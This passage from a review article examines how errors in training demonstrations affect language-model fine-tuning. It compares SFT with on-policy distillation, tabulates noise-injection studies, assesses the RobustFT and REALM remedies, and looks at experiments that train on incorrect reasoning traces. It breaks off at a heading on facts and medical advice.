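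They compared supervised fine-tuning with four kinds of on-policy training. Two were standard forms of on-policy distillation, in which the learner samples text from its own probabilities. The other two were practical versions of NAIL, in which the learner always writes its most probable token. Each pair had a "forward" version, which trains the learner on tokens drawn from the expert, and a "reverse" version, which scores tokens drawn from the learner.

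With clean demonstrations, supervised fine-tuning learned fastest, as Foster and colleagues would predict. With the noisy expert, it learned nothing, even after a million demonstrations. Both versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy, while both standard forms of on-policy distillation failed.

The standard methods' failure shows that letting the learner write the text is not enough, and frequency matching may explain why. At each step, the noisy expert has about a 17% chance of making its first error, allowing for the one random digit in seven that happens to be right. A learner that matched the expert's frequencies and sampled from them would make errors at the same rate. Choosing the most probable token removes these errors, because the right digit is still the expert's most frequent choice. In a follow-up test, a little randomness in the learner's text did no lasting harm, but a lot of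 it made both versions of NAIL much worse.

The task favours the theory because the digits after a first mistake are random, which is the theory's worst case. Sriraman and colleagues call this noise pessimistic. When they varied the length of the sum and the noise rate, the noise harmed supervised fine-tuning less for short sums and low noise rates. In some intermediate cases, supervised fine-tuning learned faster with a small amount of noise than with clean data. They suggest this happened because a few errors show the learner unusual situations that it would otherwise never see.

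The second experiment used GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The teacher was Gemma 3 1B, and the student was the smaller Gemma 3 270M, which solved 9.09% of the test problems before training. To make the teacher noisy, the researchers raised its sampling temperature, which makes improbable tokens more likely. At a temperature of 1, the teacher solved 59.89% of the test problems. At 4, it solved none, and its output often degenerated into random characters.

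With the teacher at temperature 1, every on-policy method did much better than supervised fine-tuning, and the forward versions reached about 40%. At temperature 4, supervised fine-tuning and both standard forms of on-policy distillation scored 0%, but the reverse version of NAIL still improved on the untrained student. Sriraman and colleagues are inconsistent about NAIL's forward version. They call only the reverse version effective in the main text, but report in the appendix that both rose above 9.09%.

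A teacher with no correct answers can still help, because raising the temperature flattens its probabilities but keeps their order. The most probable token at temperature 1 is still the most probable at temperature 4, and the student can learn which token that is from feedback on sensible text. A specialist with a mistaken belief differs because her most probable answer is wrong. The experiment therefore supports the claim about random errors but provides little evidence about misconceptions.

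### How realistic are the assumptions?

In the noisy-expert model, the expert makes a mistake with the same probability, η, at every step. When real experts share a systematic error, η is effectively 1 on the steps it affects, and no amount of feedback from the same experts will correct it.

The slip rate must also stay the same when the expert responds to the learner's text. An expert who reads a confusing draft may make more mistakes than when writing alone, or may accept a plausible error and continue from it. Sriraman and colleagues suggest that text sampled from a weak student gave the hot teacher little useful material to respond to on GSM8K. If poor drafts lead to poor feedback, on-policy training could start badly and improve slowly. Their bounds leave out this problem because they treat η as constant.

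Developers seldom know the noise rate, let alone the full noise distribution. Without some assumption about them, it may be impossible to tell how the expert would answer without mistakes. Suppose that 60% of the answers to the bottle problem are 28 and 40% are 43. These could come from an expert who believes the answer is 43 and slips 60% of the time, or from one who believes it is 28 and slips 40% of the time. The theorem for unknown noise assumes that the right answer is the most common one, which here is 28.

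All these guarantees also assume that the learner can represent the clean expert. This assumption can fail when a small model imitates a large one, or when a human expert relies on information that the model never receives. For these cases, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) compares the model that training selects with the best model the learner could have represented, again by their squared Hellinger distance from the expert.

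Training with the usual next-token loss can select a model that is worse than the best available one by a factor that grows with the length of the response. If the best model's squared distance from the expert is 0.0001, the selected model's may be on the order of 0.1 for responses of 1,000 tokens. In the worst case, the selected model is useless even though a good one exists. This can happen even with unlimited demonstrations from an expert who makes no mistakes, because the loss may be lower for a model that is slightly wrong at every step than for one that is closer to the expert on complete responses.

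Rohatgi and colleagues show that a modified loss can keep the factor roughly proportional to the sequence length H, and that no loss that sums a separate score for each step can do better in general. A different method could keep the factor constant, but it would take an impractical amount of computation. They also prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can entirely remove the dependence on length, even for a simplified class of language models.

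Their limit also applies to the step-by-step losses of methods such as DAgger, so on-policy training is not guaranteed to avoid it, but may still help in practice. The student on GSM8K had about a quarter of its teacher's parameters and probably could not represent the teacher exactly, yet on-policy training clearly outperformed supervised fine-tuning even at the lower temperature.

On-policy distillation also needs an expert who is available throughout training. The GSM8K experiment used 400,000 problems with responses of up to 1,024 tokens, which could require about 410 million judgements. A teacher model can supply these automatically, but human specialists cannot make that many, so training on their work still relies mainly on fixed demonstrations. According to the theory, errors can do the most damage in this setting.

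## How much does accuracy fall when errors are put into demonstrations?

Researchers can measure the harm directly by putting errors into a known share of demonstrations they believe to be correct, then training one copy of a model on the original set and another on the altered set. If the gap in accuracy is larger than the usual variation between training runs, the errors caused it.

Most of these experiments use short answers. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (Li and Sen, 2026) tests damaged training data for sentiment classification, question answering and translation. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) tests changed labels for a model that sorts messages such as support tickets. *RobustFT* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) and *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) propose remedies, but also report how ordinary SFT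 performs when the training data contains wrong answers. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) includes an experiment on long reasoning traces.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers after ordinary SFT, except that Li and Sen score question answering by F1 (word overlap with the correct answer) and translation by BLEU (overlap with a reference translation).

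| Study | Model and task | Damage | Clean data | Noise rates | Damaged data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Sen | GPT-2, sentiment | Reversed label | 91.3 | 20, 30, 40% | 90.7, 88.8, 75.5 |
| | Qwen2-0.5B, sentiment | Reversed label | 94.4 | 20, 30, 40% | 90.7, 81.6, 57.7 |
| | Llama-2-7B, sentiment | Reversed label | 94.1 | 20, 30, 40% | 91.6, 95.1, 85.1 |
| | Qwen2-0.5B, sentiment | Typos in the input | 94.4 | 20, 30, 40% | 94.2, 94.0, 94.2 |
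| | Qwen2-0.5B, sentiment | Bad grammar in the input | 94.4 | 20, 30, 40% | 94.2, 94.5, 94.3 |
| | Qwen2-0.5B, questions | Answer from another example | 68.0 | 20, 30, 40% | 60.9, 51.9, 49.7 |
| | Llama-2-7B, questions | Answer from another example | 85.7 | 20, 30, 40% | 79.0, 52.2, 73.9 |
| | Llama-2-7B, translation | Unrelated translation | 52.0 | 20, 30, 40% | 51.9, 50.0, 50.4 |
| Khan and Misri | Laya, sorting messages | Random wrong option | 86.9 | 10, 20, 40% | 86.7, 83.5, 78.1 |
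| | Laya, sorting messages | Most confusable wrong option | 86.9 | 20% | 79.4 |
| Luo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, exam questions (MMLU) | Wrong answer | 65.3 before training; no clean run | 30, 50, 70% | 59.5, 47.5, 37.3 |
| Ghiasvand and colleagues | Flan-T5 Large, five question sets | Random wrong option | 70.7 | about 37, 50, 63% | 63.9, 55.8, 47.1 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, four maths tests | Random digits | 66.3 | 20, 50, 70, 100% | 64.5, 64.2, 62.0, 2.7 |
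| | Same | Deleted steps | 66.3 | 33, 67, 100% | 62.3, 53.5, 49.5 |
| | Same | Steps from other solutions | 66.3 | 33, 67, 100% | 63.7, 52.0, 44.5 |
| | Same | Shuffled steps | 66.3 | 33, 67, 100% | 62.3, 57.2, 56.1 |

### Wrong answers to short questions

Li and Sen compared three kinds of noise in demonstrations: wrong answers (label noise), a changed character in about 10% of the input's words (typographical noise), and errors such as "is" for "are" (grammatical noise). At a noise rate of 40%, label noise lowered scores by an average of 21% relative to clean demonstrations, across three models and three tasks. Typographical and grammatical noise made little difference in most cases, and some scores rose slightly.

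The comparison is uneven because label noise makes the whole answer wrong, while an input with a few typos is still readable and paired with the right answer. The training loss also covers only the answer, so the model never learns to write the typos. The experiment shows that errors in the answer matter more than errors in the question, but it doesn't test typos in the answers.

Individual scores did not fall steadily as noise increased. Llama-2 scored 52.2 on question answering at 30% noise but 73.9 at 40%, and its sentiment score was higher at 30% noise than with clean data. Extra noise is unlikely to have helped, so chance differences between training runs probably explain much of this. Li and Sen used additional random seeds for only one of these settings, Llama-2 on sentiment at 40% noise.

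Sentiment classification is hard in theory because it has only two answers, so wrong labels all favor the same alternative. By Angluin and Laird's formula, a model learning such a task needs 25 times as much data when 40% of the labels are wrong as when none are. Qwen2's accuracy fell to 57.7%, not far above guessing, which is consistent with that.

Khan and Misri separated random errors from systematic ones. Their model, Laya, is an encoder that reads a message and a list of options and gives each option a probability. It doesn't generate text, so one mistake can't lead to another, and the results may not apply to long demonstrations. A language model wrote all 2,818 labelled messages in the training data.

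Replacing 10% of the labels with random wrong options had no detectable effect on accuracy, although a loss of up to 1.7 points can't be ruled out from a single run. Replacing 20% lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. The loss at 20% was 7.4 points when each wrong label was the option that models trained on clean labels most often confused with the right one, such as when a login question was labeled as a password question.

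The second condition made the wrong labels both consistent with one another and plausible. Khan and Misri didn't test a fixed but implausible wrong option, so we don't know how much each change contributed. They also used the test questions to find the confusable options, which may have exaggerated the difference.

Because they had trained Laya on smaller clean sets too, they could work out an exchange rate between corrupted and clean examples:

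- The full set with 20% random errors was worth about 1,098 clean examples, or 39% of its size.
- The full set with 20% confusable errors was worth about 455, or 16%.
- Half the set with 20% random errors was worth about 481, or 34%.

The full set still contained 2,270 correct examples after 548 labels had changed, but it was less useful for training than 2,270 clean examples alone would have been. Each random error cancelled the benefit of roughly two correct examples, and each confusable error more than three. These estimates depend on single runs and a fitted curve, and Khan and Misri consider only their order of magnitude reliable.

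Noise also made Laya less confident. With 40% random errors, it chose the right option 78% of the time but gave its choices an average probability of about 54%. Frequency matching would produce this pattern, since only about 60% of the labels were right. Khan and Misri also used corrupted labels to adjust the model's confidence after training, which may explain part of the drop.

### Wrong digits and broken structure

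Li and colleagues began with 4,618 correct solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model. The traces are long and include false starts, checks and changes of approach. Training on them raised the average score of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on four mathematics tests from 54.2% to 66.3%. (Li and colleagues print the starting average as 56.7%, but the four scores they list average 54.2%.)

In one condition, researchers replaced digits in the demonstrations with random ones, which can produce lines such as "1+1=3". The trained model still scored 62.0% when 70% of the digits were replaced, but only 2.7% when all of them were.

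In another set of conditions, they left the digits alone and disrupted the order of the reasoning. They deleted steps, shuffled them, or swapped them for steps from other correct solutions, and kept the final write-up intact. Damaging 67% of the steps removed most or all of the benefit of training. After training on shuffled steps, the model began more than 92% of its responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. Deleting steps also shortens the demonstrations, which could lower accuracy by itself, but swapping in other steps largely preserves their length and lowered accuracy even more.

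Li and colleagues conclude that a model learns the structure of long reasoning from demonstrations and that the content of each step matters little. Their comparison of replaced digits with shuffled steps supports a narrower claim, because the two kinds of damage also differ in how predictable they are. When 70% of the digits are replaced at random, one replacement in ten restores the original, so the original digit appears 37% of the time and each of the nine alternatives 7% of the time. The original is still by far the most common digit. When all the digits are replaced, each one appears 10% of the time, and this is also when accuracy collapsed. Shuffled steps consistently teach the model, in trace after trace, that a step need not follow from the one before it.

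Random digits also differ from ordinary mistakes. A person's mistake carries through to later lines, but the lines after a randomly altered number may still use the original, so much of the sound reasoning survives. Wrong content can do far more harm than it did in this experiment. When Misra and colleagues corrupted solutions to GSM8K problems, accuracy after SFT fell from 43.61% to 13.80%.

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct also had little arithmetic left to learn. Before this training, it already solved 84.8% of the problems in MATH500, one of the four tests. The demonstrations mainly taught it to explore and check its work at length, and wrong digits may matter more to a model that is still learning to calculate. Small differences in these results mean little. AIME 2024, another of the tests, has only 30 problems, so solving one more raises the four-test average by 0.8 points.

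### What makes the damage worse

A model that trains on the same data several times can memorise the wrong examples. Suppose it has learned the general rule from 100 examples, ten of which are wrong. It assigns a probability of 95% to the right answer and 1% to the wrong answer given in each faulty example. The 90 correct examples then add about 4.6 to the loss and the ten wrong ones about 46, so roughly 90% of the remaining loss comes from the wrong examples. The model can reduce this loss by becoming less confident on all examples or, after seeing the same ones several times, by learning the exceptions one by one.

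Li and Sen cite work by Liu and colleagues (2020), which found that neural networks learn clean patterns first and memorise wrong labels later, which is a reason to stop training early. Ghiasvand and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they used ordinary supervised fine-tuning on noisy labels, the model's accuracy on ARC, a set of science questions, reached 42.3% after 200 training steps and dropped to 40.1% after 1,000. They attribute the drop to memorisation, but they infer this from test scores. A more direct check would be to show the model its training questions again and count how often it repeats the wrong answers.

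Evidence is mixed on whether limiting how much of the model can change also helps. According to Li and Sen, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that methods such as LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, resist label noise better than full fine-tuning. But Li and Sen found no such advantage in their own test with 40% of sentiment labels reversed, where GPT-2 scored 75.5% after full fine-tuning and 73.9% with LoRA.

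Errors reduce accuracy more when the dataset is small because there are fewer correct examples to outweigh each wrong one. In Khan and Misri's experiment, 20% random noise lowered accuracy by 3.4 points with 2,818 examples and by 5.6 points with 1,413. The same number of training steps also makes more passes over a small dataset. Ghiasvand and colleagues' longer run made about 140 passes over PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with only 450 training examples, and accuracy fell even with their remedy.

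A model that already knows the task should be harder to mislead, because wrong answers conflict with what it learned in pretraining. None of these studies isolates that effect, but some results suggest it. Khan and Misri used the same corrupted labels to train a simple classifier based on word and character counts, with no pretraining. At 40% random noise, it lost 19.5 points, while Laya lost 8.7. The two models differ in many other ways, so pretraining may not be the whole explanation. The one-layer model in Sriraman and colleagues' experiment also started without relevant knowledge, and it learned nothing from SFT on noisy running totals.

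However, even faulty demonstrations can improve a model's accuracy on an unfamiliar task. Luo and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with 30% noise on five tasks. Its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 56.2% on a test of financial language but fell from 72.4% to 66.1% on ARC. The errors may have reduced accuracy more on the financial task than on ARC, but the gain from learning the task hides the loss, so only a run with clean data could show whether they did.

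### Detecting and relabelling wrong answers

RobustFT, the method that Luo and colleagues propose, uses the model itself to clean the data before training:

1. The model answers every training question twice, once directly and once by alternating between reasoning and criticism of its reasoning.
2. A checker compares both answers with the supplied one. It trusts the example if they are consistent and marks it as suspect if they aren't.
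3. For each suspect example, the model answers again with similar trusted examples in its prompt. A reviewing step combines this answer with the earlier reasoned one to produce a new label.
4. The method keeps the half of the relabelled examples on which the model was most confident, adds them to the trusted ones and trains on the result.

On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.2% after RobustFT at 30% noise and 67.6% at 70%. After ordinary SFT, it scored 59.5% and 37.3%. Much of RobustFT's advantage comes from avoiding the damage done by noisy data, since the model already scored 65.3% before fine-tuning. A simpler baseline, in which the model chose which examples to keep, did slightly worse than ordinary SFT at 30% noise and reached only 44.0% at 70%.

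RobustFT is weak on problems that the model can't solve. When the expert is right and the model is wrong, the method treats the correct demonstration as suspect and may replace it with the model's mistake. It also accepts a wrong demonstration if the model makes the same mistake as the expert. The method is therefore best suited to careless errors on questions that the model can answer.

### Weighting annotators by expertise

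REALM, from Ghiasvand and colleagues, judges the annotators instead of the individual answers. It needs to know who supplied each label but not which labels are correct. For a question Q with K possible answers, it treats the label from annotator i as a mixture:

P(label = y | Q, i) = βᵢ · p(y | Q) + (1 − βᵢ) / K

Here p(y | Q) is the model's own probability for answer y, which should come to represent the right prediction. The annotator's expertise is βᵢ. The formula reduces to ordinary SFT when βᵢ = 1 and treats the label as a uniform guess when βᵢ = 0. Training adjusts the model and the expertise values together to minimise the sum of −log P over all labels.

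Suppose there are four options and an annotator chooses one to which the model gives a probability of 1%. If the annotator's expertise is 0.95, P is 0.022 and the loss is 3.8. If the expertise is 0.1, P is 0.226 and the loss is 1.5, because the label could easily be a guess. The training signal to raise the model's probability for that option is then about a hundred times weaker than at 0.95. An annotator who repeatedly chooses options that the model rates as unlikely therefore loses influence.

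Ghiasvand and colleagues first tested REALM on labels from real crowd workers. On three datasets where annotator quality varied widely, it beat the best available alternative in all 12 comparisons, by 2.9 points on average. In one comparison, where each Wikipedia comment had a single label, it raised accuracy at spotting personal attacks from 84.7% to 92.4%. The researchers had kept only the best and worst annotators, which widened the differences that REALM uses. On a fourth dataset, whose trained raters were of similar quality, REALM did between 0.2 points worse and 0.4 points better.

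With simulated annotators on multiple-choice questions, REALM beat ordinary SFT in 152 of 162 settings, by 5.0 points on average. In one extreme case, each question had two options and three annotators, one who was right 90% of the time and two who were right 10%. About 63% of the labels were wrong, so Flan-T5 Large trained with ordinary SFT learned to prefer the wrong option and scored 26.3%. With REALM it scored 76.5%, close to the 77.8% it scored when trained on clean labels.

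The labels alone can't explain that recovery, because the two bad annotators mostly supported each other. The model's pretraining probably made the reliable annotator's answers easier to predict, so REALM could favor them even though they were in the minority. If so, REALM also depends on the model having learned something about the task in pretraining.

REALM works only when answers come from a fixed list. Written solutions have no natural equivalent of a uniform guess among K options, so the formula doesn't yet apply to most of the demonstrations that language models learn from. REALM also gives each annotator a single expertise value for a whole task, even if that person is reliable on most questions but mistaken about one kind.

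That makes it very hard for REALM to handle a shared misconception. In a four-option version of the bottle problem, suppose that three annotators are equally good on most questions, each with an expertise of 0.9. On problems about breakages, two of them choose 28 and one chooses the correct 43. The formula assumes that errors are scattered, so it cannot represent two people sharing a misconception. On these labels alone, REALM's loss is lowest when the model gives 28 a probability of about 68%, almost the same as the 67% from ordinary SFT. If all three annotators choose 28, the labels contain even less evidence that it is wrong.

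Ghiasvand and colleagues' simulations don't cover this case. In their "systematic" condition, each annotator has a different pattern of error, and under their formula some of the supposed errors are correct answers when a question has only two or three options. Another condition is closer, with two poor annotators who tended to choose the same wrong option, and REALM still did well. But those annotators were wrong 90% of the time on every kind of question, so REALM could detect them from their overall unreliability.

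## Why can wrong solutions still improve a model's reasoning?

Researchers deliberately introduced most of the errors in the experiments so far. Models also make mistakes on their own, and developers who use correctness filtering discard every solution that ends in a wrong answer. In several recent experiments, researchers trained models on those discarded solutions. In mathematics, the wrong solutions were almost as useful as correct ones, but on a reading task, training on them made the model far worse.

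### Training only on wrong solutions

In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each. An automatic checker marked the final answer correct in 22,222 of the resulting traces and incorrect in the other 25,778. The researchers trained one copy of each student model on the correct traces and another on the incorrect traces. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts, averaged over five mathematics tests.

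| Student | Before training | Correct traces only | Incorrect traces only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 |

These runs used the ordinary SFT loss, and Yu and colleagues repeated them with a second loss. Across both sets of runs, students trained on incorrect traces averaged 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct traces, and 94.7% of their gain. The share of the gain is the better measure, because the students could already solve some problems before training. Llama did worse than average. With the ordinary loss, it gained 9.2 points from incorrect traces, or 79% of the 11.7 points it gained from correct ones.

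The second loss sums −p over the tokens instead of −log p, where p is the probability the student gives each token. At a probability of 1%, the gradient of the ordinary loss is a hundred times as large as that of −p, so −p weakens the effect of mistakes the student gives a low probability. If such mistakes caused most of the gap between correct and incorrect traces, −p should have nearly closed it, but the average gap only fell from 1.0 point with the ordinary loss to 0.8 with −p.

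The results were similar with another teacher and another subject. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 38.5% after training on correct traces from Gemma 3 12B and 38.4% after training on incorrect ones. Training on science questions raised its mathematics score to 44.6% with correct traces and 43.7% with incorrect ones.

A student could still learn from one of the wrong traces, a solution for the product 8/4 × 12/8 × 16/12 × … × 2008/2004. The trace correctly cancels each numerator against the next denominator, but it numbers the terms from 2 instead of 1 and ends with 503/2 instead of 502.

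### Keeping wrong solutions alongside correct ones

Developers can usually train on both correct and incorrect traces, so the practical question is whether adding the incorrect ones helps. When Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 512 correct traces, it reached 20.4%. When they added five incorrect traces for each correct one, it reached 26.4%. The benefit shrank when they started with more correct traces.

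The larger set had 3,072 traces, compared with 512 in the smaller one. The model made 15 passes over each set, so it also trained for six times as many steps on the larger one. The gain therefore shows that adding incorrect traces is better than adding none, but not that they can replace correct ones.

A developer short of correct solutions could also get more by sampling the teacher repeatedly on problems it can solve. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues kept only correct traces and varied the number of problems they came from. Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 28.0% after training on traces from 500 problems with 128 attempts each, and 26.8% after training on traces from 16,000 problems with four attempts each. Repeated sampling may make incorrect traces unnecessary, at least in mathematics.

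*Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found an advantage in keeping incorrect traces. The study trained a reasoning model to write shorter solutions, using 1,000 traces the model had produced itself. After training on all 1,000, the model scored 50.0% on AIME25 and 53.3% on HMMT25, two competition tests with 30 problems each. After training on only the 421 traces with correct answers, it scored 43.3% and 33.3%.

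This is weak evidence about filtering. The difference on AIME25 is only two problems, and both kinds of training lowered the model's score there from 73.3%. In the main results of *Hint Tuning*, which average 16 attempts per problem, what appears to be the same trained model scores only 32.7% on HMMT25, slightly below the score for training on correct traces alone.

### Comparison with human-written solutions

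*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal et al., 2025) compared wrong solutions with right ones and with solutions written by people. Gemma-2-27B-IT supplied the model-written solutions for four tasks: competition problems (MATH), school word problems (GSM8K), short Python programs (MBPP) and Countdown. In Countdown, the solver combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 57 from 50, 42, 63 and 86. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by the smallest Gemma student, Gemma-2-2B.

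| Task | Before training, with four examples in the prompt | Human-written | Model-written, wrong | Model-written, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 17 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| GSM8K | 25 | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| MBPP | not reported | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| Countdown | 6 | no human solutions | 16 | 36 |

Training on wrong model-written solutions worked better than training on correct human ones on all three tasks where both existed. But on MATH, it raised the student's score only two points above its score with four examples in its prompt. Chandra and colleagues report each student's best score at any point during training, so all the trained scores are somewhat higher than they would be in normal use.

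On Countdown, training on right solutions worked far better than training on wrong ones. The pattern held for two other student models. Llama-3.1-8B scored 38% with right solutions and 21% with wrong ones, and Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 34% and 18%. A wrong Countdown solution may contain correct arithmetic, but it doesn't find a way to reach the target, which is most of the task.

### A task where wrong solutions did harm

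*Reasoning Towards Fairness* (Kabra, Jha and Reddy, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning traces for SQuAD-v2, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage. It then tested the model on BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal stereotypes about groups of people. Some BBQ passages don't contain the answer, and the model should then say so instead of guessing from a stereotype. The table averages the scores for questions about age, religion and nationality.

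| Training traces | Correct when the passage lacks the answer (%) | Correct when the passage contains the answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 71.0 |
| Correct only | 79.0 | 90.6 |
| All | 59.0 | 78.2 |
| Incorrect only | 13.5 | 15.7 |

Training on incorrect traces alone destroyed most of the model's ability to find an answer that was in the passage. Adding them to the correct traces also hurt performance, unlike in the mathematics experiments. Kabra and colleagues don't say how large these training sets were, but too little data is unlikely to explain the collapse, since a fifth of their usual training data gave almost the full benefit. All these scores came from automatic text matching, so answers in an unexpected format could explain part of the drop.

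The earlier distinction between random and systematic errors suggests one reason for the difference. Whether a passage contains the answer is a yes-or-no decision, so two wrong decisions on the same question always agree. Incorrect traces could therefore consistently train the model to claim an answer is present when it is missing, and the reverse. Mathematics problems allow many different wrong answers, so incorrect traces for the same problem need not agree. The low scores in both columns fit this account, but Kabra and colleagues don't report how many of the wrong traces misjudged whether the passage contained the answer.

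### Which comparisons are fair?

Correct and incorrect traces usually differ in more than correctness. An easy problem that the teacher solves in 15 of 16 attempts contributes 15 correct traces and one incorrect one, while a problem the teacher never solves contributes 16 incorrect traces. Incorrect traces therefore come from harder problems on average. They may also be longer, and there may be more of them.

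| Comparison | Wrong traces or mixed set | Correct traces | Same problems? | Length matched? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, separate sets | 25,778 | 22,222 | Same pool, in different proportions | No |
| Yu and colleagues, added traces | 3,072 in the mixed set | 512 | No | No |
| Chandra and colleagues, MATH | 6,076 | 5,809 | Where the teacher produced both kinds | No |
| Chandra and colleagues, GSM8K | 594 | 594 | No, correct ones chosen at random | No |
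| Chandra and colleagues, MBPP | 354 | 354 | 250 shared | No |
| Chandra and colleagues, Countdown | 7,131 | 7,131 | Not stated | No |
| Fan and colleagues | 1,000 in the mixed set | 421 | No | No |
| Kabra and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | No | No |

None of these comparisons controls for number, length and difficulty together. The MBPP test comes closest to matching number and difficulty, and every student did better there with right solutions, by 2 to 6 points. In a few other cases, wrong solutions beat right ones from the same teacher, by 1 or 2 points on GSM8K for the Gemma and Llama students and by 1 point on MATH for the Llama and Qwen students. The wrong GSM8K solutions all came from problems the teacher had failed at least once, whereas the right ones came from a random sample. Harder problems may have made up for the mistakes, although differences this small could also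 be due to chance.

A cleaner test would use one correct and one incorrect trace of similar length for each problem. The correct traces would probably have a small advantage in mathematics, judging by the MBPP results and most runs in Yu and colleagues' main experiment.

### What does the student learn?

Yu and colleagues argue that students mainly learn a form of reasoning, such as breaking a problem into parts and working through it at length. Their results for repeated attempts support this. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 62.8% of the test problems at least once in 16 attempts, but only 19.1% of single attempts succeeded. Training on either kind of trace more than doubled the success rate of single attempts, while the share solved at least once in 16 rose only to about 70%. So most of the improvement was on problems the student could already solve occasionally.

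Training Qwen3-8B-Base on 444 problems that it could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts improved it about as much as training it on 3,000 random problems, so new knowledge is unlikely to be the main cause of the improvement. Some of the improvement may come from learning something simpler than reasoning, such as stating a final answer clearly and then stopping. None of these experiments measures that effect separately.

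Another explanation is that most steps in a wrong trace are right. Chandra and colleagues checked by hand a small sample of ten wrong and ten right solutions from each of two teachers. Thirteen of the 20 wrong solutions had only minor problems, and six of the 20 right ones reached the answer by faulty reasoning.

One of their problems asks how many ways a student can choose four courses from six if the four must include English and at least one of two mathematics courses. One solution counted the same case three times and reached the correct answer, 9, by luck. Another split the problem into the correct three cases but miscounted two of them and got the wrong answer. Filtering for correct answers would keep the first solution and discard the second, which used the better method.

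To test how much error a student model can tolerate, Chandra and colleagues asked the teacher for completely flawed solutions, one of which multiplied a ratio of lemons to lemonade by the square root of the number of lemons. They mixed these with correct solutions and trained Gemma-2-2B on MATH. Accuracy was 23% with no flawed solutions, 18% when a quarter were flawed, 14% when half were, and 8% when all were. Before training, the student had scored 12% without examples in its prompt, so training only on completely flawed solutions made it worse, whereas training on the teacher's natural mistakes had raised its score to 19%. An orderly layout is therefore not enough by itself to improve accuracy, at least on this task.

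Correct steps matter less when the student model can reach the answer without them. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) used reading questions in which the trace first names the question type and then quotes the relevant fact. They built one training set with correct traces and another in which every trace had the wrong type and the wrong fact. Both sets had the same questions and the same correct answers, so the comparison controls for the number and difficulty of the questions, although the errors are artificial.

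The wrong traces did not consistently lower accuracy. One trained model was asked where a man worked while he also had a job at a university. Its trace quoted an irrelevant post from 1959, but it still gave the right employer. When a trace has no useful connection to the answer, the model can learn to write the trace and then take the answer directly from the passage. The experiment does not show what happens when the answers are wrong too.

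### Does familiar wording explain the gain?

Chandra and colleagues emphasise that model-written solutions also resemble what the student would write anyway. When training began on MATH, the loss per token was 0.86 on human solutions, 0.57 on right model-written ones and 0.58 on wrong ones, so the student already assigned the model-written text a higher probability. To test whether this mattered, they had the teacher paraphrase the human solutions without changing the mathematics. Accuracy on MATH rose from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma-2-9B.

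Paraphrasing keeps the problems and the correctness of the solutions the same, so this is one of the better-controlled comparisons. But it changed the measured similarity only slightly. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, fell from 3.996 to 3.873. In the paper's printed example, the paraphrase also adds a line stating the final answer, so clearer formatting may have contributed.

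Familiar wording can help explain why model-written solutions outperform human ones. It can't explain why right and wrong solutions from the same teacher are almost equally useful, because both are equally familiar. It also isn't enough for learning, since training on the completely flawed solutions reduced accuracy even though their initial loss was just 0.59.

The length and difficulty of wrong traces may explain some of the results, especially those of Fan and colleagues. Their filter removed many long attempts at hard problems, and the standard deviation of trace length fell from about 36,300 tokens to 8,300. Length probably matters less in Yu and colleagues' main experiment. With the ordinary loss, students trained on incorrect traces wrote responses at most 4% longer than students trained on correct ones, which suggests the two sets of traces were similar in length.

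### Why planted errors do more damage

Naturally wrong solutions differ from the planted errors described earlier largely in how much of each demonstration is wrong. Suppose every solution has 20 steps and each step has a 3.8% chance of a slip. About 54% of the solutions then contain at least one slip, which matches the share of incorrect traces in Yu and colleagues' data. Those solutions have 1.4 slips on average, so a training set in which every final answer is wrong can have errors in only about 7% of its steps.

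The noise rate is much higher when a demonstration is a single label than when it is a long trace, because a wrong label leaves nothing correct to learn. GSM8K solutions fall in between. They have only a few steps, so one planted mistake affects a large part of the solution. This may be why Misra and colleagues found such a large drop after corrupting them. Li and colleagues shuffled the steps of long traces, which damages the connections throughout a trace even though each step is correct on its own.

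Natural slips also tend to vary between attempts. If the teacher makes a different mistake each time, the correct step usually remains the most common one at each point, much as the original digit did when Li and colleagues replaced 70% of digits at random. Yu and colleagues tested their student models on the problems used for training. Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy rose from 13.1% to 34.6% after training on incorrect traces, and to 36.4% after training on correct ones. The model trained on incorrect traces had therefore not simply memorised the wrong answers.

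Despite that result, a student could have learned a systematic error from its teacher. Yu and colleagues measured accuracy, not how often a student repeated its teacher's mistakes. If the teacher misread one type of problem in the same way on all 16 attempts, the student could have copied the misreading while improving on everything else. Yu and colleagues caution that many of their incorrect traces were nearly correct and that their conclusion applies mainly to local mistakes.

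### Facts and medical advice

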